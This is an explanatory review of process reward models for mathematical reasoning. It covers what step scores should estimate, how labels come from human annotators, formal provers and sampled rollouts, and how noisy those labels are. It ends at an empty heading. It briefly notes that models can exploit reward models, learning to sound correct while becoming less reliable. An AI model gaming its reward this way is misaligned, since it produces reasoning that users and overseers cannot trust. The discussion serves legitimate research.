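# What a step-level reward should estimate: correctness, eventual success or progress

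## Three meanings of a step score

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's written solution step by step. Most research on PRMs concerns mathematics, where a step is usually a line or a paragraph and a program can check the final answer. The older and simpler outcome reward model (ORM) learns only from whether final answers are right. Developers use both kinds to pick the best of several solutions and to train language models. A PRM offers finer guidance because it can locate where a solution goes wrong. But researchers disagree about whether a step's score should estimate if the step is valid, how likely the solution is to end in the right answer, or how much the step changed that likelihood.

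### Reward models and their uses

The ORM goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which used GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems. For each training problem, Cobbe and colleagues had a language model write 100 solutions, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. On a new problem, the verifier ranked another 100 solutions, and the top one became the answer. Cobbe and colleagues noted that this labeling counts a solution as good even if it reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning.

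*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared ORMs and PRMs on the same collection. Both models predicted "correct" or "incorrect" after every step, and only the training labels differed. For the ORM, every step was labeled according to whether the solution's final answer was correct. For the PRM, human annotators marked the first major mistake, and a step was labeled correct if no such mistake had occurred up to that point. An ORM can therefore score steps too, and its score partway through a solution estimates the chance that the solution will eventually reach the correct answer.

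The simplest use of a reward model is Best-of-N, which means sampling N complete solutions to a problem and keeping the one with the highest score. A PRM gives several scores per solution, so the developer also needs a rule for combining them. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplied the step scores to get the probability that every step is correct. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the lowest step score. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that using only the last step's score worked best for its PRM.

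Step scores can also guide a search while solutions are still incomplete. In beam search, as Snell and colleagues ran it, a language model might write 16 candidate first steps. The PRM scores them, the program keeps the best four, and the language model writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 candidates again. This repeats until the solutions are complete or 40 rounds have passed. In each round, the PRM scores prefixes, meaning the problem and all steps written so far.

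In reinforcement learning the score becomes a reward, and training makes the language model more likely to write steps that scored high. A reward for the final answer alone gives little information about the steps of a long solution. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst case, which arises in GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Wang and colleagues instead gave a reward at the end of each step, and *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes combining the average step score with the reward for a correct answer. Errors in the score matter more in training than in selection, because the language model adapts to them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a PRM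 rewards plausible steps instead of valid ones, a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

Researchers can also test step scores directly with *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 solutions to problems from grade-school to olympiad level. The task is to identify the earliest wrong step in each solution or report that there is none. Human experts supplied the reference answers. The main metric, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions that contain an error and accuracy on solutions that do not, so a model that never reports an error scores zero.

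### Prefixes as states, steps as actions

Reinforcement learning has a standard vocabulary for scores that look ahead. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given state. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, apply this to written solutions: the prefix is the state *s*, the next step is the action *a*, and the language model is the policy, written π. Adding the step to the prefix gives the next state. Three quantities follow, all of them defined under π:

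- The success value of a step, Q(*s*, *a*), is the probability that π reaches the right final answer when it continues from prefix *s* with step *a* added.
- The state value, V(*s*), is the probability that π reaches the right final answer from *s*, before it has written the next step. It equals the average of Q(*s*, *a*) over the steps that π might write there, each weighted by its probability.
- Progress, A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*), is the change in the chance of success that the step brings. The usual name in reinforcement learning is the advantage.

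Since a step turns one prefix into the next, the state value after a step equals the success value of that step. Progress is therefore the difference between two successive success values. Over a whole solution, these differences add up to the final value minus the starting value. At any prefix, the average progress of the steps π would write is zero, so a step with positive progress is better than π's average step there.

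Eventual success and progress can only be defined for a specific policy, because a strong model may easily finish a solution from a prefix where a weak one fails. Step correctness doesn't depend on the policy, since a step's validity depends only on what precedes it.

### A worked example

A shop takes 25% off a 40-dollar shirt and then adds 10% tax. The customer should pay 33 dollars, 30 for the shirt and 3 in tax. Suppose a language model writes the four steps below. The success values are invented for the example.

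| Step | Text | Correctness | Success value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (the problem alone) | | 0.70 | |
| 1 | The discount is 25% of 40, which is 10. | 1 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 2 | The sale price is 40 − 10 = 20. | 0 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| 3 | Wait, 40 − 10 is 30. The sale price is 30. | 1 | 0.90 | +0.60 |
| 4 | With 10% tax the total is 30 + 3 = 33. | 1 | 1.00 | +0.10 |

This policy solves the problem 70% of the time when it starts from the beginning. It still succeeds 30% of the time after the false subtraction in step 2, because it sometimes corrects the error, as it does here. Step 2 is a recovered error, which is a wrong step after which a continuation still reaches the right answer. Its correctness is 0, its progress is strongly negative, and its success value is 0.3.

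In practice nobody knows the success value exactly, so developers estimate it from rollouts, which are sampled continuations of a prefix to a final answer. They call the policy that generates the rollouts the completer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two common labels. Each rollout scores 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The soft label is the mean of these scores, and the hard label is their maximum. With eight independent rollouts after step 2, the soft label is 0.30 on average. The hard label is 0 only if all eight rollouts fail, which happens with probability 0.7^8, or about 6%, so the line "40 − 10 = 20" would receive a positive hard label about 94% of the time.

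That 94% is also the success value of a different policy that gets eight tries from the same prefix and succeeds if any of them works. Setlur and colleagues give the general rule: a policy that solves a problem with probability *p* solves it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^K when it has K tries and a perfect checker to choose among them. Changing the policy also changes progress. With four tries instead of one, the value is 0.998 before step 2 and 0.760 after it, so the same wrong line lowers the value by 0.24 instead of 0.50.

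The progress column sums to 0.30, the difference between 0.70 and 1.00. Any solution that ends in a stated answer of 33 has the same sum, so the total cannot be used to distinguish solutions that contain mistakes from those that don't. The error and its repair together add +0.10, the same as a direct move from 0.80 to 0.90, so a policy gains no total reward by making a mistake in order to fix it.

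Success values and progress always agree on which next step to take from a single prefix, because V(*s*) is the same for every candidate. They can disagree when a search compares steps from different prefixes. Suppose a beam search holds step 3 and an empty remark that the model has just added to a different partial solution, whose success value was already 0.95. The remark ranks higher by success value, at 0.95 to 0.90, but step 3 ranks higher by progress, at 0.60 to zero, although the other partial solution is more likely to end well. Setlur and colleagues avoid this drawback by adding progress to the success value instead of ranking by progress alone.

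In Best-of-N selection, this solution's rank depends on how its step scores are combined. Multiplying correctness scores from a perfect judge gives it 0, so it loses to any flawless solution. With success values, using the last step's score gives it 1.00, which ties with a flawless solution, and using the lowest score gives it 0.30.

The correctness column depends on how steps after a mistake are labeled. The table judges each step on its own, so the repair in step 3 counts as valid. Uesato and colleagues marked everything from the first major mistake onward as incorrect, which would give 1, 0, 0, 0. The main definition in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same sequence because it counts every extension of a faulty prefix as faulty, although they set self-correcting solutions aside when they state it. Lightman and colleagues supervised their PRM only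 up to the first incorrect step, so steps 3 and 4 would have no label. ProcessBench also stops at the first incorrect step. Zheng and colleagues explain that a later step can follow valid algebra from a false number, which makes its own correctness debatable.

Gan and colleagues object that this treatment misses repairs, which current reasoning models often make. At each step, their PRM estimates the probability that the step breaks a valid solution and the probability that it repairs an invalid one. A solution is valid after a step if it was valid and the step did not break it, or if it was invalid and the step repaired it, so the score is the sum of the probabilities of these two cases. With perfect estimates, the steps in the shirt example score 1, 0, 1, 1. The score describes the current state of the solution, so a valid step gets a 0 if it leaves an earlier error uncorrected.

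### Valid steps that do not help

Suppose the first line had been "We need the price of a 40-dollar shirt after a discount and tax." The line is valid, so its correctness is 1. If it doesn't change the policy's chance of success, its success value stays at 0.70 and its progress is 0. Setlur and colleagues use a similar restatement to argue against rewarding success values. Under a policy strong enough to solve the problem from any point, the line would score near 1 even though it contributes nothing.

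A valid step can also make success less likely. Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5. The short way is to notice that the remainders of successive powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 3, 1, so the answer is 1. A solution that starts computing all 85 digits with "7 × 7 = 49, 49 × 7 = 343" contains no mistake so far. But if the policy rarely abandons such a plan and usually makes an arithmetic error along the way, the success value might fall from 0.60 to 0.15 (again invented numbers), for a progress of −0.45.

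Human labelling schemes have had to account for such steps. Lightman and colleagues let annotators mark a step as neutral, for instance when it was a poor suggestion but technically valid. Uesato and colleagues define major mistakes to include false statements and any step that must be undone before the right solution is possible. The second criterion concerns what remains possible after the step, rather than what a particular policy is likely to do.

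### The dispute

Setlur and colleagues describe the correctness view as the conventional one and attribute it to Uesato, Lightman and their colleagues. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) defend it most explicitly, in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They reserve the name PRM for a model that evaluates whether the current step is correct, and call a model that predicts future success a value model. They argue that rollout labels confuse the two, because a completer can reach the right answer after a wrong step or fail to reach it after a correct one. Jia and colleagues add that errors are hard to locate when a step's score depends on what comes after it.

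Wang and colleagues take the success-value position. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, because they see reaching a well-founded result as the purpose of reasoning. They concede that this definition introduces some noise but find that it trains a good PRM. Snell and colleagues chose the same target for a practical reason. They first tried PRM800K, the public set of human step labels from Lightman and colleagues, and found that even Best-of-N could easily exploit the resulting PRM. They suspected that the labelled solutions, which came from a different language model, were too unlike those of their own model, so they used rollouts instead. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, also define the quality of a step as the success probability of its prefix. They point out that a scorer in the middle of a search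 has no access to the rest of the solution, and that even a prefix with no obvious error may not lead to the right answer.

Setlur and colleagues argue that step rewards should measure progress. In their view, these rewards exist to help the base policy, the one being improved, find right final answers, and it may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to get there. They argue that a success value mixes how good a step is with how promising the prefix before it already was. Their process advantage verifiers estimate progress under a separate "prover" policy, and they use this estimate alongside the outcome reward. Later work uses related targets. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, score how far a step shifts a model's probabilities towards the right answer and away from wrong ones. For models that carry out tasks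 in many actions, *AgentPRM* (2025) combines the chance of success with progress between steps.

Part of the disagreement is about what "PRM" means. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines a PRM as a model that estimates whether a step is "useful or correct", which covers every side. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that some of the literature treats PRMs as value functions and state that they mean correctness. Agreeing on a definition would not settle which score works best, and the answer may depend on what the score is used for.

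The clearest early hint comes from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who trained PRMs on the same 860,000 solutions with two kinds of label, one from rollouts and one from a language model that judged each step. In Best-of-8 selection, the PRM trained on rollout labels reached an average accuracy of 65.9%, against 65.3% for the one trained on the judge's labels. On ProcessBench, which tests error detection, the judge's labels gave the higher average F1, 46.5 against 40.1. A third PRM, trained on a smaller set of human labels, came last in selection at 64.9% and first on ProcessBench at 56.5. The gaps on ProcessBench are much larger than those in selection. The selection results deserve little weight, since the three PRMs are within one point of each other and all score below a majority vote among the eight answers, which reaches 66.2%.

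A reversal of this kind is plausible because solutions with correct answers often contain wrong steps. Among ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level set. Open models from 2024 and earlier wrote these solutions. Flawed solutions like these are good enough for someone who only needs the answer, but not for a student who wants to learn the method. Uesato and colleagues observe that they are hard to filter out because checking the final answer doesn't catch them.

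## What human and formal checkers label as a correct step

A PRM that scores step correctness needs training steps labeled right or wrong. Researchers have taken these labels from human annotators and from formal tools, programs that check logical inferences mechanically. The labeling rules define errors differently, and some also cover eventual success or progress, which a pure correctness label would leave out.

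### The first major mistake

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a grade-school problem, its reference solution and a language model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. They defined a major mistake as a false statement or a step the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution.

A step can therefore be a major mistake even if it contains nothing false. In the shirt problem, a line such as "Next, take 10% of the original 40 dollars as tax" only states a plan, but the plan leads to 34 dollars instead of 33, so the solver would have to drop it. In effect, annotators had to judge whether a perfect solver who never retracts a step could still reach the correct answer.

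The training set was small, with 1,560 solutions to 530 problems and 9,856 step labels. Uesato and colleagues chose problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and sampled three solutions to each. Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 passed a test that required them to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. Two annotators independently labeled 20% of the problems. Uesato and colleagues then removed all the work of four annotators who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time, which was about a fifth of the data. For a separate validation set of 162 solutions, they resolved the disagreements by hand.

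### Positive, neutral and negative steps

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues asked labelers to mark each step as positive, neutral or negative. According to the appendix on the labeling instructions, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative, including a true step with a computation that is hard to verify. Labelers judged progress by impression, and nobody measured a change in any policy's chance of success.

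In the main text of the same paper, however, a positive step is correct and reasonable, and a neutral label indicates ambiguity. A line that only restates the shirt problem is neutral under the appendix's rule because it adds nothing, but it could be positive under the main text's. The long multiplication in the 7^100 example is also hard to label. Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, it isn't a major mistake, because it contains nothing false and the short method is still available. A PRM800K labeler could call it neutral, as a poor but valid suggestion, or negative, as an unreasonable one.

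Lightman and colleagues lost much of the progress information when they used the labels. Their PRM predicted the probability of each class, and they tried counting neutral steps as positive or as negative when ranking solutions. Counting them as positive worked better, but it removes the distinction between a step that advances the solution and a valid step that doesn't.

Lightman and colleagues showed labelers the correct final answer but no reference solution, so labelers could tell whether a solution's final answer was right when they judged its steps. They withheld the reference solution to avoid biasing labelers towards one route, and supplied the answer because it could help labelers notice their own misunderstandings.

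In the first of two collection phases, labelers rated several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all were negative. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in what Lightman and colleagues call "endless sequences of neutral steps", which were reasonable but made very slow progress. A search program that accepts every valid step may likewise never reach a solution.

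Phase 1 supplied only about 5% of the labels. In phase 2, the language model generated whole solutions in advance, and labelers stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues mostly selected solutions that their current PRM scored highly despite a wrong final answer, because labeling these would improve it the most. Only 13.2% of the phase 2 solutions were correct, compared with 85.1% in phase 1. As a result, PRM800K probably contains few recovered errors, where correctness and eventual success differ most clearly.

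### Steps after the first error

Suppose the shirt solution never corrected its false sale price of 20 dollars and continued: "The tax is 10% of 20, which is 2, so the total is 22." An annotator who checks whether the step follows from the previous ones would accept it, but one who checks whether the total is right would reject it. Annotators avoid this ambiguity when they stop labeling at the first error.

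Lightman and colleagues had two further reasons to stop at the first error. First, it kept the comparison with outcome labels fair. Both kinds of label carry the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one, step labels up to the first error add only its location. Labels beyond that point would have given the PRM a larger advantage. Second, marking the first error added little work for labelers, who already have to look for it when they judge a whole solution without an answer to check against.

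Two papers from 2026 handle the ambiguity as Uesato and colleagues did, by labeling prefixes instead of isolated steps. Jia and colleagues call the correctness of later steps ill-defined and label each prefix by whether it contains an error, so the position of the first error determines all the labels. Gadetsky and colleagues use that position as the training target. If *r*ₜ is the PRM's probability that step *t* is correct, the probability that the first error is at step *j* is

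*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ⱼ₋₁ × (1 − *r*ⱼ).

Nothing after step *j* enters the formula.

The convention gives every solution a clear label, but it does not record a second, unrelated mistake or a repair. Gan and colleagues designed their score so that it could rise again after a repair, but to test it on ProcessBench they had to treat the first step where it fell below 0.5 as the location of the error.

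### Labels from formal tools

A formal tool can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises if both are written in an exact logical language. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) applied Uesato and colleagues' first-error rule to the output of Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead checked each step separately. They trained PRMs on 40,000 formal steps written by small language models, 20,000 for logic problems and 20,000 for proofs about grade-school word problems. Half of the steps were wrong.

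For the logic problems, the checker was Z3, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together. A step is valid if its premises and the negation of its conclusion cannot all be true. In the paper's example, the given facts are A, "A implies B" and "B implies C", and the goal is to prove C. A step that derives B from A and "A implies B" passes. A step that derives C from B and "A implies B" fails, even though C follows from the given facts, because those two premises leave open whether C is true. The step should have cited "B implies C" instead of "A implies B".

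For the proofs, Kamoi and colleagues used Isabelle, another proof assistant, which normally stops at the first error. To check every step, they ran it once per step and put a placeholder, which Isabelle accepts without proof, in all the other steps. Each label therefore assumes that the other steps are correct. The shirt solution's inference from 20 to 22 would count as correct under this rule but incorrect under the prefix rule.

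Kamoi and colleagues then tested the PRMs on solutions in ordinary language, comparing each with its base model without the extra training. In Best-of-7 selection on four mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 53.0% to 54.7% for the PRM built on Llama 3.1 8B and from 64.8% to 66.2% for the one built on Qwen 2.5 7B. On three reasoning tasks unlike the training data, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.0% for the Llama model and from 69.7% to 70.7% for the Qwen model. The gain was more consistent in scoring individual steps. On ProcessBench, the probability that a randomly chosen correct step outscores a wrong one rose by about ten percentage points for both models. Training on the labels evidently helps with informal mathematics too, although the gains in choosing answers are mostly small.

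*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to label the steps of proofs written in ordinary language. A version of Anthropic's Claude wrote each proof in one attempt, pairing every sentence with a line of Lean code. The model received no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes stayed in the proofs. Steps before the first failing line count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. The dataset, also called LeanPRM, contains 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labeled steps, and 4,264 of the proofs contain an error.

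The weak point of this method is the match between the sentence and the code. One proof in the initial pool shows that if *d* divides *n*, then 2^*d* − 1 divides 2^*n* − 1. Its third step uses the fact that *x* − *y* divides *x*^*m* − *y*^*m*. The argument is sound, but the Lean line names the library result for this fact in a form that the installed version doesn't accept. The line therefore fails, and the labeling rule would mark this step and the two after it as incorrect.

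To catch such cases, a language model reads Lean's error message in a second call, tries once to fix plain syntax errors, and assigns each remaining failure to one of ten classes. Six classes cover mathematical faults and four cover faults in the formal code. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues audited the result by showing flagged steps to another Claude model without their labels. In the four code classes, that model judged between 77% and 93% of the flagged steps sound, so the researchers removed every proof whose first failure was in one of these classes. This removed 35.8% of the incorrect proofs in the pool, including the one about 2^*d* − 1.

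The audit also raises doubts about the labels they kept. In each of the two largest mathematical classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, the judge rated 13 of 30 flagged steps as sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute most of these to code failures that the second call had misclassified as mathematical errors. The positive labels look much more reliable. In a separate check of whole proofs, the judge disputed only 1 of the 52 labeled correct. However, the judge came from the same model family as the model that wrote the proofs, so it may miss some of the same errors.

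Even with this noise, the labels were useful for training. After training on LeanPRM, a model with 4 billion parameters labeled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 held-out proofs, against 60.3% after equally long training on PRM800K and 48.2% without training on either. The held-out proofs came from the same pipeline as LeanPRM, which favors the model trained on it. On human-graded proofs for olympiad problems, a more independent test, that model's accuracies on correct and incorrect proofs averaged 66.4%, against 57.0% for the model trained on PRM800K. It's unclear how much of this advantage comes from Lean's labels, because LeanPRM consists of proofs, while PRM800K consists of problems with short answers.

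### Missing justifications

Formal tools are also stricter than people about true but poorly supported steps. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues told annotators to count wrong calculations, invalid deductions and misunderstood concepts as errors, but to count missing conditions or justifications only if they affected the solution's validity. Annotators were otherwise to rely on their own expertise. LeanPRM's labels mark the first step that isn't justified, whether or not the gap affects the solution's validity.

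One proof in LeanPRM's held-out set contains a step that is true but labelled unjustified. The problem gives 1,985 distinct numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, and asks for four whose product is a fourth power. There are nine such primes, so each number has one of 2⁹ = 512 patterns of odd and even exponents, and two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square. The fifth step claims that any *n* such numbers contain at least (*n* − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. This is true, because whenever more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must match and can be set aside. The proof describes this induction in one long sentence. The Lean line for the step fails, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues label the step an unjustified assumption because they think the text doesn't establish the count. Two of the four commercial models they tested accepted the entire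 proof, and the other two objected only to the next step.

In another proof, the nineteenth and last step defines S as a sum, and the proof stops before its conclusion. Defining S is harmless, but the labeling rule marks the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect, so here the label describes what is missing after the step.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that this difference in conventions explains most of why their model scores lower on ProcessBench than the one trained on PRM800K. If so, their model should often report an error earlier than the human annotators did. They counted such early flags at three points in a longer training run and found 158, then 236, then 379, out of 3,400 solutions. They caution that the training data also changed during the run and that nobody has checked whether the early flags point to real gaps. Wrong labels could produce the same pattern,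 because if many of the steps that Lean flagged were sound, as the audit suggests, a model trained on them would learn to flag sound steps.

Kamoi and colleagues observed a similar side effect on a problem that asks for the integer *x* that satisfies 3/5 < *x*/7 < 7/9. A solution rounds the upper limit for *x* from 5.444… to 5.44. Their trained PRM gave this step a score of 0.68, down from 1.00 before training. The rounding is inexact, but the answer is 5 either way. Whether to penalize the step depends on whether the user wants a proof or only the answer.

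### How far annotators agree

Human labels avoid the problem of translating steps into code, but they depend on annotators agreeing. After removing unreliable annotators, Uesato and colleagues measured 92% agreement on the location of the first mistake in their training data. They note that this figure is slightly too high because they measured it on the same problems they had used to decide which annotators to remove.

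For solutions with a correct final answer, Uesato and colleagues asked annotators only whether the whole solution was free of mistakes. Annotators agreed 87% of the time, but most of these solutions had no mistake, so two people labeling at random with the same frequencies would agree about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34, where 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers explain that a wrong final answer usually goes with a clear-cut mistake, whereas a faulty step on the way to a right answer can be subtler. In one solution, a boat takes in two liters of water for every ten feet, but the model writes that it takes in 0.2 liters "for every 10 feet" instead of "for every foot". The final answer, 16 liters, is correct.

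Such disagreement makes it hard to say how common recovered errors are. Among the solutions with correct answers from one of Uesato and colleagues' models, both annotators found a wrong step in 2.1%, and at least one did in 22.8%.

Zheng and colleagues had three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics label each solution. If the three disagreed, up to two more joined until three people had given the same verdict, and solutions that never reached this point were dropped. This rule and other checks removed about 30% of all solutions. The first three experts had often disagreed even on the solutions that remained. On grade-school problems, all three agreed on 95.9% of the solutions without errors and 66.7% of those with an error. On the hardest set, the figures were 80.1% and 47.8%. Solutions with errors leave more room for disagreement because the experts had to name the same step.

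The experts found the problems so difficult that Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions. The boundaries between steps are also partly artificial, because a language model re-divided the solutions into paragraphs of more even size. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a similar benchmark for science and logic, lost only about 15% of its data, but it required just two of three annotators to agree.

ProcessBench's labels are therefore good evidence about errors that several experts can locate at the same step. They provide little evidence about borderline steps, because many of those were in the discarded 30%. Once someone has written such a step as code, Lean can definitively accept or reject that code, but the code can fail even when the mathematics is sound, as the 2^*d* − 1 proof shows.

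## Estimating the chance of success by sampling completions

Human annotators and proof assistants label a step by examining it. With rollouts, a language model instead continues the solution from that step several times, and a program compares the final answers with a known one. This makes it practical to produce millions of labels, but a few rollouts give only a rough estimate of the success value and an even rougher one of progress.

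### The Math-Shepherd procedure

Wang and colleagues based their definition of a step's quality, "its potential to deduce the correct answer", on Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs. In its classic form, the program judges a position by playing many games from it to the end, partly at random, and counting the wins. Math-Shepherd judges a prefix instead of a position and treats a correct final answer as a win.

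The procedure for labeling step *i* of a solution is as follows:

1. Cut the solution after step *i* and discard the rest.
2. Give the completer the problem and the first *i* steps, and let it write *N* continuations, each ending in an answer.
3. Compare the answers *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ with the reference answer *g*.
4. Turn the comparisons into a hard or a soft label *y*ᵢ.

In symbols, the two labels are:

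- Hard: *y*ᵢ = 1 if *a*ⱼ = *g* for at least one *j*, and 0 otherwise.
- Soft: *y*ᵢ = (number of answers equal to *g*) / *N*.

The program repeats this for every step. The PRM then learns to predict the labels by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, where *r*ᵢ is its score for step *i*:

Loss = −Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *r*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *r*ᵢ)]

A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the label is 1 and 2.30 if it is 0, so confident mistakes are expensive.

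Wang and colleagues drew their problems from GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems. Two language models each wrote 15 solutions per problem, and about 440,000 remained after duplicates were removed. The completer, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, wrote eight rollouts per step, so a ten-step solution required 80. Wang and colleagues list the computing cost as a limitation, though they consider it far lower than the cost of human annotation.

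They trained on hard labels for convenience, because a language model can learn a yes-or-no label as an ordinary next word. This choice changes what the PRM estimates. If the PRM is trained on many similar prefixes with success value *V*, the loss is lowest when its score equals their average label. For soft labels that average is *V*, but for hard labels it is the chance that at least one rollout succeeds. With eight rollouts this chance exceeds 0.94 for every *V* above 0.3, so the score barely separates good prefixes from mediocre ones. More rollouts make a soft label more accurate, but they make a hard label more likely to be positive whenever success is possible. A prefix with a success value of 0.05 gets a positive hard label 34% of the time with eight rollouts and 96% of the time with 64.

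Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such weak positives in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*. Their dataset contains 3.17 million steps from solutions to problems with images, with 16 rollouts per step. Under hard labels, only 3.6% of the steps count as wrong. They trained PRMs on different quarters of the data and tested how well each found errors that humans had marked. The PRM trained on a quarter that favored solutions with both positive and negative labels did better than the one trained on the quarter with the lowest success rates, though both quarters had similar shares of negative steps. The researchers attribute the difference to unreliable positives in the low-success quarter. Training on a tenth of the data, selected for mixed labels and high success rates among the positives, worked as well as training on the full set.

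### Binary search for the first failure

If a PRM only needs labels up to the first error, a program doesn't have to test every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which looks for the first error in a wrong solution by binary search. It runs rollouts from the midpoint. If any succeed, it treats the first half as correct and continues searching in the second half. If all fail, it continues in the first half. In the paper's example, some rollouts succeed after step 4 and after step 6, but none succeed after step 7, so OmegaPRM labels step 7 as the first error.

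With binary search, the number of rollouts for a solution with *M* steps grows with log *M* instead of *M*. OmegaPRM divides a solution into about 16 pieces and uses eight rollouts per test, so it needs four tests and 32 rollouts, instead of 128 rollouts to test every piece. It also stores all rollouts in a tree and starts new searches from those with wrong answers, preferring short rollouts whose starting prefix had a high success rate. With the same computing budget, testing every step produced 200,000 labeled examples and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many. Binary search accounts for only about a factor of four, so most of the gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts.

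The search is valid only if rollouts succeed at every point before the first error and fail at every point after it. Luo and colleagues assume this when they posit "no false positives or negatives". If the completer also wrote the solution, part of the assumption follows from the definitions. A state's value is an average over the possible next steps, so if it is exactly zero, none of those steps can lead to the right answer.

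But eight failed rollouts don't prove that the value is zero. Suppose the first four steps of a solution to a hard problem are valid and have a success value of 0.10. All eight rollouts fail with probability 0.9^8, or 43%. The search then moves to the first half, and if rollouts succeed after steps 2 and 3, it labels step 4 as the first error. It never tests the later steps, where a successful rollout would have shown that this label was wrong. Luo and colleagues reduced such noise by removing problems that were too hard or too easy for the model. If the completer instead recovers from a wrong step, the search makes the opposite mistake and looks for the error among the later steps.

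*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) analyzes searches in which each test can give a wrong result. The simplest remedy is to repeat each test, and the number of repetitions grows with the inverse square of the margin to be detected. The analysis requires the probability of success to move in only one direction along the sequence, but success values can both rise and fall. In the shirt example they run 0.70, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 1.00, so repetition alone can't guarantee that the search finds the error.

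*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant called EpicPRM. It passes a step if the estimated chance of success after that step is more than half the chance at the start of the problem, rather than requiring only a single success. In the shirt example, the false subtraction lowers the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.30, which is 43% of the initial value, so the step fails, whereas a hard label would almost always be positive. EpicPRM also uses more rollouts on harder problems and starts searching for the error earlier in their solutions, because errors tended to come earlier there. Together, these changes reduce the work of labeling by 64% compared with testing the steps in order.

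### How noisy the labels are

Every rollout from a given prefix succeeds with the same probability *V*, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* that the soft label is therefore unbiased, meaning that it equals *V* on average, and that its variance is *V*(1 − *V*)/*N*. The standard error, or typical size of the error, is the square root of the variance. For *V* = 0.5 and eight rollouts, it is √(0.25/8), or about 0.18, and 29% of the labels would be off by at least 0.25.

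A progress label is the difference between two such estimates, and the variances of independent estimates add. If both values are near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is √(0.18² + 0.18²), or about 0.25. The first step of the shirt solution raises the success value from 0.70 to 0.80. With eight rollouts before the step and eight after it, the measured progress would be negative 22% of the time and exactly zero 21% of the time. The false subtraction in step 2 is easier to detect, because a drop of 0.50 is more than twice its standard error.

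When success values are near 0.5, estimating one with a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 rollouts. Estimating progress, the difference between the values at two prefixes, with the same standard error takes 200 rollouts from each prefix. The small size of typical progress values increases the number of rollouts needed even more. Success values range from 0 to 1, so a rough estimate is often enough to separate a promising prefix from a hopeless one, but the progress of an ordinary valid step may be only a few hundredths. If a change must be twice its standard error to count as detected, detecting a change of 0.10 takes 200 rollouts per prefix, and detecting a change of 0.02 takes 5,000.

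Neighboring progress labels also share an estimate. If the rollouts after step 2 happen to succeed too often, the label for step 2 will be too high and the label for step 3 too low. Training can average out much of this noise, since the training data contains many similar prefixes and the errors don't lean high or low, but a PRM needs more labels when they are noisier.

### Getting more from the same rollouts

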